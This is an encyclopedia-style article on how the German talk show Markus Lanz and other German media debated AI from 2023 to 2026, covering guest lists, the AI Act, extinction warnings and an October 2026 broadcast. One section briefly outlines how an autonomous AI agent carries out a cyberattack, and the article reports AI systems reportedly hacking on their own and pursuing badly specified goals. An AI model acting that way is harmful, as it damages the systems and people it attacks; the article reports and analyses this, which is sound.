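# Artificial intelligence on the German talk show Markus Lanz, 2023–2025

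## The programme and the debate it joined

*Markus Lanz* is a late-night talk show on the German public broadcaster ZDF, named after its host. It has run since 3 June 2008 and airs on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday nights for about 75 minutes. It has no fixed subject. On the programme's home page, ZDF promises current topics that matter to society, handled in an entertaining and journalistically sound way. Over a few weeks, these can include a war, a new film, a football match and somebody's life story, as well as artificial intelligence (AI).

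Four or five guests meet in a studio in Hamburg-Altona, usually a few hours before the broadcast, though some editions are live. Lanz introduces them with texts he writes himself, then questions them mostly one at a time, and the others can join in. For a big story, the programme sometimes invites two guests on the same topic, such as a politician and a journalist. According to the *Markus Lanz* entry in TMDB, a film and television database, the guests' task is to contribute their personal experiences, which is an unusual role for a computer scientist.

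Another TV database, Mewayz's *Markus Lanz*, counts 138 broadcasts in 2023, 138 in 2024 and 139 in 2025. These are not ZDF's own figures, but they look plausible. The news agency dpa, in Express' *Letzte Lanz-Show* (2026), reported 133 broadcasts for the season from late August 2025 to mid-July 2026. Mewayz's counts for the three years total 415 broadcasts, or about 520 hours of talk.

About one and a half million people watch each broadcast as it airs, according to the same dpa report. This figure excludes anyone who streams the programme later. It is close to the pre-pandemic level. *Die Talkshow-Gesellschaft* (Fröhlich and Hillje, 2020) gives an average of 1.61 million for 2018, then the programme's record, and 1.4 million for 2019. These viewers are probably not young. *Tendenzen im Zuschauerverhalten* (Zubayr, Haddad and Kupferschmitt, 2026) reports that people aged 50 or over made up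 80 percent of the German television audience in 2025, up from two thirds in 2018. If the audience of *Markus Lanz* is similar, many of the people who hear an argument there about AI and jobs are near retirement or already retired.

### A technical argument in fifteen minutes

A 75-minute programme with four or five guests gives each of them 15 to 19 minutes, minus the time Lanz spends talking. That is workable for a politician with a prepared message, but harder for someone whose point depends on a definition, particularly if Lanz interrupts to rephrase the point for the audience.

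Kobe wrote out one such exchange in *Faktencheck zur Sendung „Markus Lanz“ vom 17.07.2025*, a fact-check from the Technical University of Dresden. The Green politician Jürgen Trittin said that China had connected 100 gigawatts of solar power to its grid in four months. Lanz interrupted to ask how much capacity a nuclear power station has. The answer was one to two gigawatts. Lanz said that this meant 100 nuclear power stations. Trittin replied that one couldn't quite put it that way, but that the order of magnitude was right, and moved on to the combustion engine.

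The comparison was wrong by a factor of about ten. Solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sun and produce nothing at night. By Kobe's calculation, 100 gigawatts of panels in China deliver an average of 11 gigawatts over the year, or 96 terawatt-hours, which about ten nuclear power stations could supply. Kobe thinks Trittin knew the comparison was false, but Trittin may have been in a hurry. He partly corrected it and then changed the subject, and nobody else in the studio had a chance to return to it.

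This is a single exchange about energy, chosen by a critic, but the same problem can arise with other topics. The host wants a picture the audience can remember, the picture leaves out a condition on which the number depends, and the guest must either use limited time to explain the condition or move on to the next point. A forecast of how many jobs AI will "affect" can be distorted in the same way, because the number depends on what counts as "affected".

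Lanz's interruptions had already caused him trouble in January 2014, when he interviewed Sahra Wagenknecht, then a deputy leader of the Left party, and repeatedly cut in on her and asked leading questions. An online petition to ZDF demanding his dismissal collected more than 230,000 signatures within a few days. *Talk Show Baloney and Europe's Future*, a Truthout opinion column hostile to Lanz, reported that thousands of people added comments, most of them very angry. Lanz said he regretted his behaviour, which he called "rustic and even personal".

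The signatures reflect anger, much of which may have come from people who simply agreed with Wagenknecht. Interrupting is justified when a politician is dodging a question, but a researcher adding a necessary qualification can look to the host much like a politician who is stalling.

### Who gets a seat

Editors of German talk shows have tended to choose guests who can cope with this. Gäbler (2011) followed the main political talk shows for three months in 2011 and concluded in *„... und unseren täglichen Talk gib uns heute!“* that guests above all had to "work" on television, which meant being quick and having strong opinions, and that expertise came second.

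In a study for the think tank Das Progressive Zentrum, Fröhlich and Hillje examined the guest lists and topics of 1,208 broadcasts between March 2017 and March 2020, plus those from the first weeks of the pandemic. They sorted guests by the part of society they came from, and politicians also by level of government. Their main results cover four other programmes (*Anne Will*, *hart aber fair*, *Maischberger* and *Maybrit Illner*). They used *Markus Lanz* only for occasional comparisons, so the figures describe the genre more than this show.

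Two thirds of the guests came from politics and the media, while 8.8 percent came from science, 6.4 percent from business and 2.7 percent from organised civil society. Only 7.3 percent of the politicians worked at the European level, where the EU makes its AI law. Of the guests from business and working life, eight in ten represented employers and few were trade unionists, which is a weakness in any discussion of whose jobs AI puts at risk.

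The mix of guests does shift with the subject. In the first weeks of the pandemic, the share of scientists rose to 26.5 percent, three times the usual figure. Welsch (2023), in *Russlands Aggression gegenüber der Ukraine in den deutschen Talkshows 2013–2023*, found a smaller rise after Russia's full-scale invasion: researchers and other experts went from 16 to 22 percent of guests, and military specialists from 4 to 8 percent. For the economy, INSM's *Wirtschaftsthemen finden in Polit-Talkshows von ARD und ZDF nur selten statt* (2026) provides a count that includes *Markus Lanz*. INSM is a campaign group funded by the employers' associations of the metal and electrical industries. It complains that business people get too few seats, so it has an interest in the result.

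| Count | Broadcasts | Politics and media | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fröhlich and Hillje | Four political talk shows, 2017–2020 | about 67% | 8.8% |
| Welsch | Talk shows on Russia and Ukraine, February 2022 to February 2023 | 64% | 22%, plus 8% military specialists |
| INSM | Talk shows on the economy, 2025 | 68% | 14% (economists) |

The categories don't match exactly, but politicians and journalists hold about two thirds of the seats in all three. A broadcast on AI would therefore probably include more researchers than an ordinary one, but they would still be in the minority.

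The most frequent guest on *Markus Lanz* in the 2025/26 season was ZDF's Washington correspondent, Elmar Theveßen, with 18 appearances. Two newspaper journalists followed with eleven each, then a security scholar and a conservative defence politician with seven each. None of the roughly two dozen guests that the news agency dpa named is known for work on AI.

Theveßen's 18 appearances also show the limits of a guest list. ZDF pointed out that he often joined by video link for only part of a broadcast, so the number of appearances does not measure speaking time. A list also does not show who turned down an invitation, what a guest argued, or whether the host let the guest finish. Welsch identified who had been in the studio and drew conclusions about the slant of the debate from the guests' known positions, but he did not try to reconstruct the arguments because they filled some 19,500 minutes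 since February 2022 alone. Three years of *Markus Lanz* run to about 31,000 minutes.

### Reconstructing a past broadcast

Recordings would settle most questions, but the ZDF Mediathek, the broadcaster's streaming service, keeps each one only for a limited time. Freie Universität Berlin told readers in *Christian Lammert debates Trump's first weeks in office* (2017) that they could watch its political scientist's 31 January appearance until 1 May, three months later.

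The remaining sources are written. ZDF gives each broadcast a programme page listing the date, guests and subjects. These pages are the best evidence of who appeared, but they give almost no evidence of what was said, and they can omit a subject altogether. Welsch included a broadcast only if its title or the announcement of its guests pointed to Russia or Ukraine. The same method applied to AI would miss every conversation that turned to AI from another subject, which may happen often on a show without a fixed subject.

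Press reviews, in which newspapers recount and judge a broadcast, usually the next day, do contain quotations, but reviewers pick them for effect. Fröhlich and Hillje complain that reviewers often wildly overstate what a single broadcast can do. They cite the claim in an April 2020 headline that, after one talk-show appearance, the politician Armin Laschet would never become chancellor. The pieces that Express linked beside its guest statistics have a similar tone: a lawyer's "sharp criticism" of Israel, a state premier in a difficult position, a former minister who kept his temper under needling questions. A guest who spends ten minutes explaining how something works gives a headline writer very little to use, so a guest may have made a careful qualification that no review mentions.

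A guest's university or company often records the appearance too. The Berlin notice gives the date, the other three guests and the topics. Copenhagen Business School's *Markus Lanz* (2021) is less informative. It gives the date, 18 May 2021, and the address of ZDF's programme page, but lists two people who appear to be fellow guests under "Producer/Author". Institutions record these appearances because they are proud of them, so they have no reason to include unflattering details, such as the host interrupting their professor.

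Fact-checks like Kobe's give exact quotations and the minute at which they were spoken, but cover only a tiny part of a broadcast. Press attributions to Lanz can also mislead, because a remark may come from his separate Audible podcast with the philosopher Richard David Precht.

### ChatGPT and the AI Act

The debate that *Markus Lanz* joined in 2023 began in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. It learns which words are likely to follow others, so it can write, and it can answer questions because an answer is a likely continuation of a question. A likely answer may be false, which is why the same system can impress one guest and alarm another.

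The release of ChatGPT let people with no technical training question such a system in everyday language. It also made AI a more natural subject for a talk show, because viewers could try the system themselves before hearing anyone argue about it. In 2011, Gäbler had found that these programmes mostly debated what everyone was already talking about and largely ignored the internet and computers.

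The political side of the debate concerned the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, dated 13 June 2024. Its requirements depend on the risk that a use of AI poses. That approach does not suit language models well, because the same model may draft a birthday greeting and assess a job applicant. The Act has separate rules for models that can serve many different tasks, which it calls general-purpose models.

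The AI Act has come into force in stages since 2024. Chapter five, which covers large language models among other things, took effect in summer 2025, according to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the responsible authorities and set rules on violations and on support for innovation. Germany missed that deadline because its coalition government had collapsed at the end of 2024. A ministry draft from September 2025 would give the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, but Germany had still not met its obligation when Science Media Center reviewed the situation in 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed revisions to the EU's digital laws.

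Critics say that the AI Act holds back innovation, is ambiguous in parts, and is poorly suited to newer developments such as language models. Its defenders point to data and consumer protection and, more recently, to the spread of realistic AI-generated nude and war images. The broadcast date matters when comparing these arguments across the three years. A guest who attacked or praised the Act in 2023 was discussing a text that legislators could still change. From August 2025, the rules for language models were in force, but Germany had not yet decided who would enforce them.

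## The broadcasts of 2023

At least one of the 138 broadcasts of *Markus Lanz* in 2023 probably dealt with AI, since the show follows the news and ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by early February. However, no specific broadcast, guest or argument has been confirmed. The wider public debate that year is easier to document. German experts set out their positions in press briefings, in journals and on other programmes, and anyone who came to the studio to talk about AI could have drawn on them.

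The newspaper Tagesspiegel ran roughly forty items touching on Lanz or his programme in about 2022 and 2023, and none of the summaries mentions AI. About seven concern Friedrich Merz, the leader of the conservative CDU, and his remarks on integration after the New Year's Eve riots. The closest to a technology story is a report on fake adverts claiming that the police had arrested Lanz. Newspapers report selectively on talk shows, so this is weak evidence that AI was absent from the programme.

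### AI panels on other programmes

Other German programmes also discussed AI, and their broadcasts are easy to mistake for editions of *Markus Lanz*. One example is an appearance by Alena Buyx, then chair of the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament. *Discussion about Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from TUM, her university in Munich, records that she discussed AI on ZDF, but the programme was the political magazine *Berlin direkt*.

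A second notice, MIRMI's *Robots and artificial intelligence*, comes from the same university's robotics institute. It lists Buyx on a panel with Judith Gerlach, Bavaria's minister for digital affairs, the physicist and television presenter Ranga Yogeshwar, and the AI entrepreneur Dagmar Schuller. A Pepper robot running ChatGPT joined them at the table. The notice does not name the programme. A panel devoted entirely to AI suggests a show other than Lanz's, although four guests would fit his studio.

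The international broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) put together a more academic panel. DW's *AI* (2023) lists the guests for 8 June as the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Raúl Rojas, Judith Simon of the Ethics Council, and Janosch Delcker, DW's technology correspondent. In Munich's list, only Buyx held an academic post, and Schuller was also vice-president of the regional chamber of industry and commerce. Neither panel included a trade unionist.

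Seating a robot among the guests encourages viewers to think of a language model as a person. Budrich and Esser (2023) criticized this habit in *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft?* In their view, the public debate swung between visions of doom and enthusiasm for progress, and people on both sides gave computing power human traits. These were mostly bad traits, above all a hunger for power and a wish to get one's own way at everyone else's expense.

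That is a fair criticism of many headlines, but an AI system could do harm without wanting power. It could competently pursue a badly specified goal. A guest who wanted to dismiss the risk would have to address that possibility too.

### The call for a pause

In mid-March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the original ChatGPT. Later that month, an open letter called for a six-month pause in the training of large AI models.

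Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, mocked the idea on Twitter by imagining the Catholic Church in 1440 imposing a six-month moratorium on the printing press, for fear that common people would read the Bible for themselves and society would collapse. An essayist in Blätter, a German political monthly, quoted the tweet and called the comparison dubious. The essayist thought AI's supporters typically argued this way, presenting a new product as a liberation so that its critics seemed to be standing in the way of social progress.

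LeCun's comparison would work well on a talk show, but it rests on three assumptions:

1. The people asking for a pause resemble the Church, in that they want to protect their own control over knowledge.
2. The feared harm is imaginary.
3. A language model resembles a printing press closely enough for the history of one to predict the effects of the other.

The first is an accusation about motives, which could be true of some signatories without making the letter wrong. The same accusation could be made against LeCun, whose employer was developing large models. The second looks obvious only because the joke is set in the past, and even there it isn't quite right. Printing helped to spread the Reformation, and long religious wars followed as well as wider literacy. The third is the weakest, because a press reproduces text that somebody has written, whereas a language model produces new text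 that its developers cannot fully predict.

LeCun had a point that a halt to training could leave the technology in the hands of the few companies that already had it. The *Blätter* essayist's criticism of his rhetoric doesn't refute this or show that six months would have been enough to make anything safer. No pause took place, so nobody can check either side's expectations.

A few days earlier, on 20 March, the German Ethics Council (2023) had published an opinion on humans and machines, covering fields such as cancer diagnosis, tutoring systems and online recommendations. Buyx summed up its ethical baseline in two rules: AI must foster human flourishing, and it "must not be used to replace people". These rules concern how people use existing models, whereas the letter was about whether companies should train stronger ones at all.

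Her second rule is hard to apply because software can replace people in different ways. Suppose a hospital uses software to read scans. The software replaces a doctor in one task, but the doctor may keep the job and spend the time saved with patients. If the hospital then employs fewer doctors, the software has replaced people in a stronger sense. Or the hospital may keep the same number of doctors, but they approve whatever the software suggests, so no person really makes the decision any more. Banning all three would rule out most automation. It would be much easier to defend a ban on only the third, though that would leave the question of jobs open.

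### The extinction warning

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023), about 350 executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

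The German summary that Graphic News supplied with this report changed the statement's meaning. According to the summary, the experts fear that AI will become as deadly as pandemics or nuclear weapons. The signatories had compared priorities, and an unlikely risk can deserve high priority if the harm would be large enough. They gave no probability, date or account of how the extinction would come about, and they proposed no measures, which made it easy for people who disagreed on all those points to sign the same sentence. The statement therefore contains no forecast that anyone could check in December 2026.

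The appeal's authority comes from the people who signed it. The writer Karl von Wendt relied on this when Heil interviewed him about uncontrollable AI in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*. He named researchers who had signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, whom many regard as a founder of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who had been warning of the danger for years. He added that the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman had signed a similar appeal shortly before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Von Wendt conceded that Kahneman was no AI expert, but said he knew a great deal about the mental weaknesses that lead people to misjudge new risks.

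The researchers' signatures matter because the executives may have had commercial motives for signing. A company head who calls a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors, and may hope for rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Such motives are much less plausible for a university professor. The list shows only that many well-informed people took the risk seriously, not how many equally well-informed people declined to sign. Some prominent researchers, including LeCun, disagreed. Kahneman's expertise could support either side, since people can overrate a new and vivid danger as well as underrate it.

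Interviewers on n-tv and ZDF asked Buyx about a recent warning from developers and scientists. It was probably this one, because TUM mentions that the head of the company behind ChatGPT had joined it. She neither endorsed nor rejected the warning. She said that AI brought great opportunities and various risks, and that societies had to shape and control it. She also described it as developing rapidly and, to a certain extent, on its own. That could mean that the systems learn things nobody programmed into them, or that companies are moving faster than the public can follow. The distinction matters because the remedy would be technical research in the first case and law in the second.

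Two press briefings suggest how far the debate moved during the year. Science Media Center Germany's *Sprachmodelle, Robotik, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion* (2023) records a discussion on 23 March about what would come next for language models and robots. The speakers were the social psychologist Nicole Krämer, the computational linguist Hinrich Schütze and Marc Toussaint, who had helped to develop PaLM-E, a language model for controlling robots. Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023) covers a briefing on 1 December about whether AI was on the way to superintelligence, a subject that many had associated with science fiction. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The panel consisted of the AI researchers Holger Hoos, Kristian Kersting and Marcus Liwicki and the media ethicist Jessica Heesen. They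 also discussed alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Three years later, the question about superintelligence was still open, and AI models were far more capable than any the panel could have used.

### Regulating models or their uses

In the autumn, the dispute over the AI Act was about whether it should regulate general-purpose models themselves or only particular uses of them. A small company might, for example, build a tool for sorting job applications on another company's language model. If the law covers only the use, the small company is responsible for the tool's faults, including those that come from the model's training, which it can't inspect or fix. If the law also covers the model, its developer has to deal with some of those faults at the source, but it then has duties and costs even if most customers use the model for something harmless.

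While the Act was still a draft, Jonas Andrulis, the head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, argued in a written statement to the Bundestag that the uncertainty was already making many organisations hold back on innovation. The drafts kept changing, he wrote, and contained many legal terms without a settled meaning. They also deliberately left many details open. Standards bodies would fill some of the gaps first, followed by the supervisory authorities, and competitors would also be involved. The European Court of Justice would provide clarity only after several more years, and until then a company could not judge the risk of investing.

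This objection is more precise than the usual one that regulation kills innovation. It concerns vagueness, so a strict law with clear terms would largely meet it. But precise terms quickly become outdated. A broadly worded law can at least be interpreted to cover ChatGPT, which a detailed list of the AI systems of 2021 would have missed. Andrulis also had an interest in the matter, since his company developed language models and would have to comply.

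His forecast of a long wait has held up well so far. Those who wanted binding rules for general-purpose models won the autumn dispute, but Germany's delay in settling enforcement and the Commission's proposed revisions have prolonged the uncertainty. Whether that uncertainty prevented much innovation in Germany is harder to establish, because companies rarely announce the products they decided against, and a shortage of capital or computing power could have stopped the same projects.

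## The broadcasts of 2024 and 2025, compared with one of October 2026

Some *Markus Lanz* broadcasts in 2024 and 2025 very probably dealt with AI, but their dates, guests and arguments are unconfirmed, including anything said about jobs, the AI Act or Europe's dependence on American companies. Only the AI broadcast of 20 October 2026 has a confirmed date and guest list.

In the meantime, ChatGPT had become an everyday tool. *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, cites OpenAI figures up to July 2025 showing that 700 million people used it every week, about a tenth of the world's population. The foundation adds that they wrote 18 *Billionen* (trillion) messages a week, which would be more than 25,000 per user. This is almost certainly a mistranslation of the English "billion", since 18 billion would be about 26 per user. The worldwide total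 gives little idea of how many of Lanz's mostly older viewers used ChatGPT.

### The guests of 20 October 2026

ZDF's programme page, *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026* (2026), lists two subjects: the danger from AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and the uses of robots. The guests were the AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, Christoph Schell, who heads the robot manufacturer KUKA, and the digital technology commentator Sascha Lobo.

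Two of the four panelists were academics, a much higher share than in any of the three talk-show counts, and none was a politician. The panel was typical, however, in that Schell spoke from an employer's position and nobody represented the people who might work beside his robots or lose their jobs to them.

ZDF put only Lobo's name in the page title. Ewald's (2026) review, *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat*, also opens with Lobo describing his struggle to suppress his gag reflex. Gäbler found in 2011 that talk-show guests above all had to "work" on television, and this seems to apply to the coverage as well.

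### Agents that attack computers

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by itself, using software tools. In a cyberattack, it might search a network for machines that respond, identify the software running on one of them, try a known weakness, and use the error message to choose its next attempt. In 2023, a chatbot could describe each of these steps, but a person had to carry them out. With an agent, the attacker needs less skill and much less time, and can run many attempts at once.

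Defenders can also use agents to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Whether this cancels out the attackers' gain depends largely on how quickly organizations install the repairs. A company with a good security team may benefit, while a small hospital that installs updates months late may be worse off, though both have access to the same tools.

The public argument in 2023 was mostly about what models might do later, but by the time the programme aired, the danger was no longer hypothetical. The news agency dpa had reported on 25 September, in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Gates*, that warnings of existential risk were multiplying after AI had carried out hacking attacks on its own.

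### A billion deaths

One of those warnings set off the exchange that Ewald put first. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had told the American broadcaster NBC that AI could trigger events in which up to a billion people die. Lobo's gag reflex was a response to this statement. Lanz shared Lobo's irritation and said his own reflex was to get "incredibly worked up" about it.

There are good arguments against Gates's claim, but disgust is not one of them. The words "could" and "up to" make the claim almost impossible to refute, and it gives as little detail as the extinction statement of May 2023. But its vagueness doesn't make it false. If the chance of such an event were only one in a thousand, the expected loss would still be a million lives, which would justify considerable precaution. A critic of Gates has to argue either that the probability is far lower or that the proposed precautions would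 not reduce it.

Express' *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht* (2026) portrays Lanz differently. In it, Uszkoreit describes how fast AI is developing, while Lanz urgently warns of the consequences. The two accounts are compatible, since a person can find a figure of a billion deaths irresponsible and still be worried about AI. However, someone who read only one of them would think Lanz was either tired of AI warnings or issuing them himself.

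According to the Express headline, Lanz "had to" interrupt a female expert who was speaking about "relatively catastrophic" doomsday scenarios, but the headline does not give the reason. The expert must have been Buyx, the only woman among the guests. She was not necessarily predicting these scenarios, and in 2023 she had declined to either endorse or reject a similar warning. With "relatively", she may have been starting to distinguish a disaster that kills many people from one that ends humanity, or the word may have been a slip that any host would have wanted her to explain.

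### Whether AI is already superintelligent

The sister paper of Express appears to have run the same article under another headline, so the two count as one review. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* (2026) presents the evening as a dispute over risks between the researcher, the ethicist and the digital expert, and leaves Schell out of it. The question in the title is new. Lanz's guests discussed whether superintelligence had arrived, while the panel at the Science Media Center Germany briefing in December 2023 had discussed whether AI was on the way to it.

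The headline names the three participants but not their positions. Much of a dispute over whether superintelligence has arrived depends on how it is defined. The usual definition refers to "nearly all" intellectual tasks, and "nearly all" is hard to interpret. Models outperform specialists in some fields but still fail at some ordinary tasks, so both sides can cite accurate examples. Chess programs have played far better than any human for decades, yet nobody calls them superintelligent. The argument is therefore about how many such abilities one system must combine, and how reliably.

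The word "superintelligence" had also become political. On 8 October, twelve days before the broadcast, n-tv's *Trump droht* (2026) reported that the American president wanted it to replace the term "artificial intelligence" and flatly rejected any slowdown in the technology's development. His online platform had not yet adopted the new term. If it caught on, even a spam filter would be called superintelligence, and the word could no longer mark a threshold that might call for special safeguards.

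The answer matters less to the evening's announced subject than the headline suggests, because an agent that is good at breaking into computers could break into a hospital's even if it were hopeless at everything else.

### Progress, regulation and the call for the state

Schell opened by complaining that people in Germany talked much less about progress than about regulation, and he saw a certain contradiction in that. Ewald objected, writing that the question of control had some justification, as became clear during the rest of the evening.

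A good argument supports Schell's complaint. When a robot injures someone, everybody can see the harm and ask why the authorities allowed it. But if workers hurt their backs doing heavy lifting that a robot would have spared them had a rule not delayed it, their injuries look like ordinary bad luck, and nobody blames the rule. Public debate will therefore tend to give too much weight to harm done by robots. Schell has a commercial interest in the matter, as Andrulis did in 2023, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

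The case for regulation is strongest where buyers can't judge the risk. A factory can test how much weight a robot arm lifts, but it can't easily test how a robot controlled by a trained model will behave in a situation that neither the factory nor the manufacturer thought of. Compulsory testing would put the cost on the manufacturer, which knows most about the system, and could help sales if customers came to trust the result. Cyberattacks largely harm people who never bought the product, so the market gives the developer even less reason to prevent that harm.

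Germany's record on the AI Act fits Schell's description only in part. The country had talked about regulation at length but done little to apply it. The ministry draft on enforcement that Science Media Center discussed with legal scholars in 2026 is not binding until the cabinet approves it and parliament passes it. Strict German enforcement can therefore hardly have held back firms like Schell's up to then, though uncertainty about future enforcement could have, as Andrulis argued.

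Some AI companies were also turning to governments. According to one headline of Ewald's review, Lobo explained why the AI giants were calling for "Father State", and according to the other, why they were calling for Trump. Neither headline includes his explanation. The two calls differ, because a company that calls for the state may want binding rules, public money or protection from competitors, while as of October 2026 Trump had refused to regulate the industry.

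He was under some pressure to reconsider. n-tv's *Gespräche über Regulierung von KI* (2026) reported on 29 September that he was about to meet technology executives at the White House to discuss regulation. Many American voters had come to favour stricter rules after incidents with AI systems, and resistance to building data centres was growing.

Another ZDF talk show, *Maybrit Illner*, gave more attention to the European side of this argument. In early December 2026, the Social Democrat Karl Lauterbach and the Christian Democrat Thomas Jarzombek clashed there over Europe's AI rules. According to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Sicherheitsexpertin warnt bei Illner vor der Macht der Tech-Konzerne* (2026), they agreed that the balance of power between states and technology companies was shifting massively. A security expert on the panel doubted that states still had the upper hand. Schell and his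 critics were arguing about how much Germany should regulate, but if she is right, it may be losing the power to regulate the largest companies at all.
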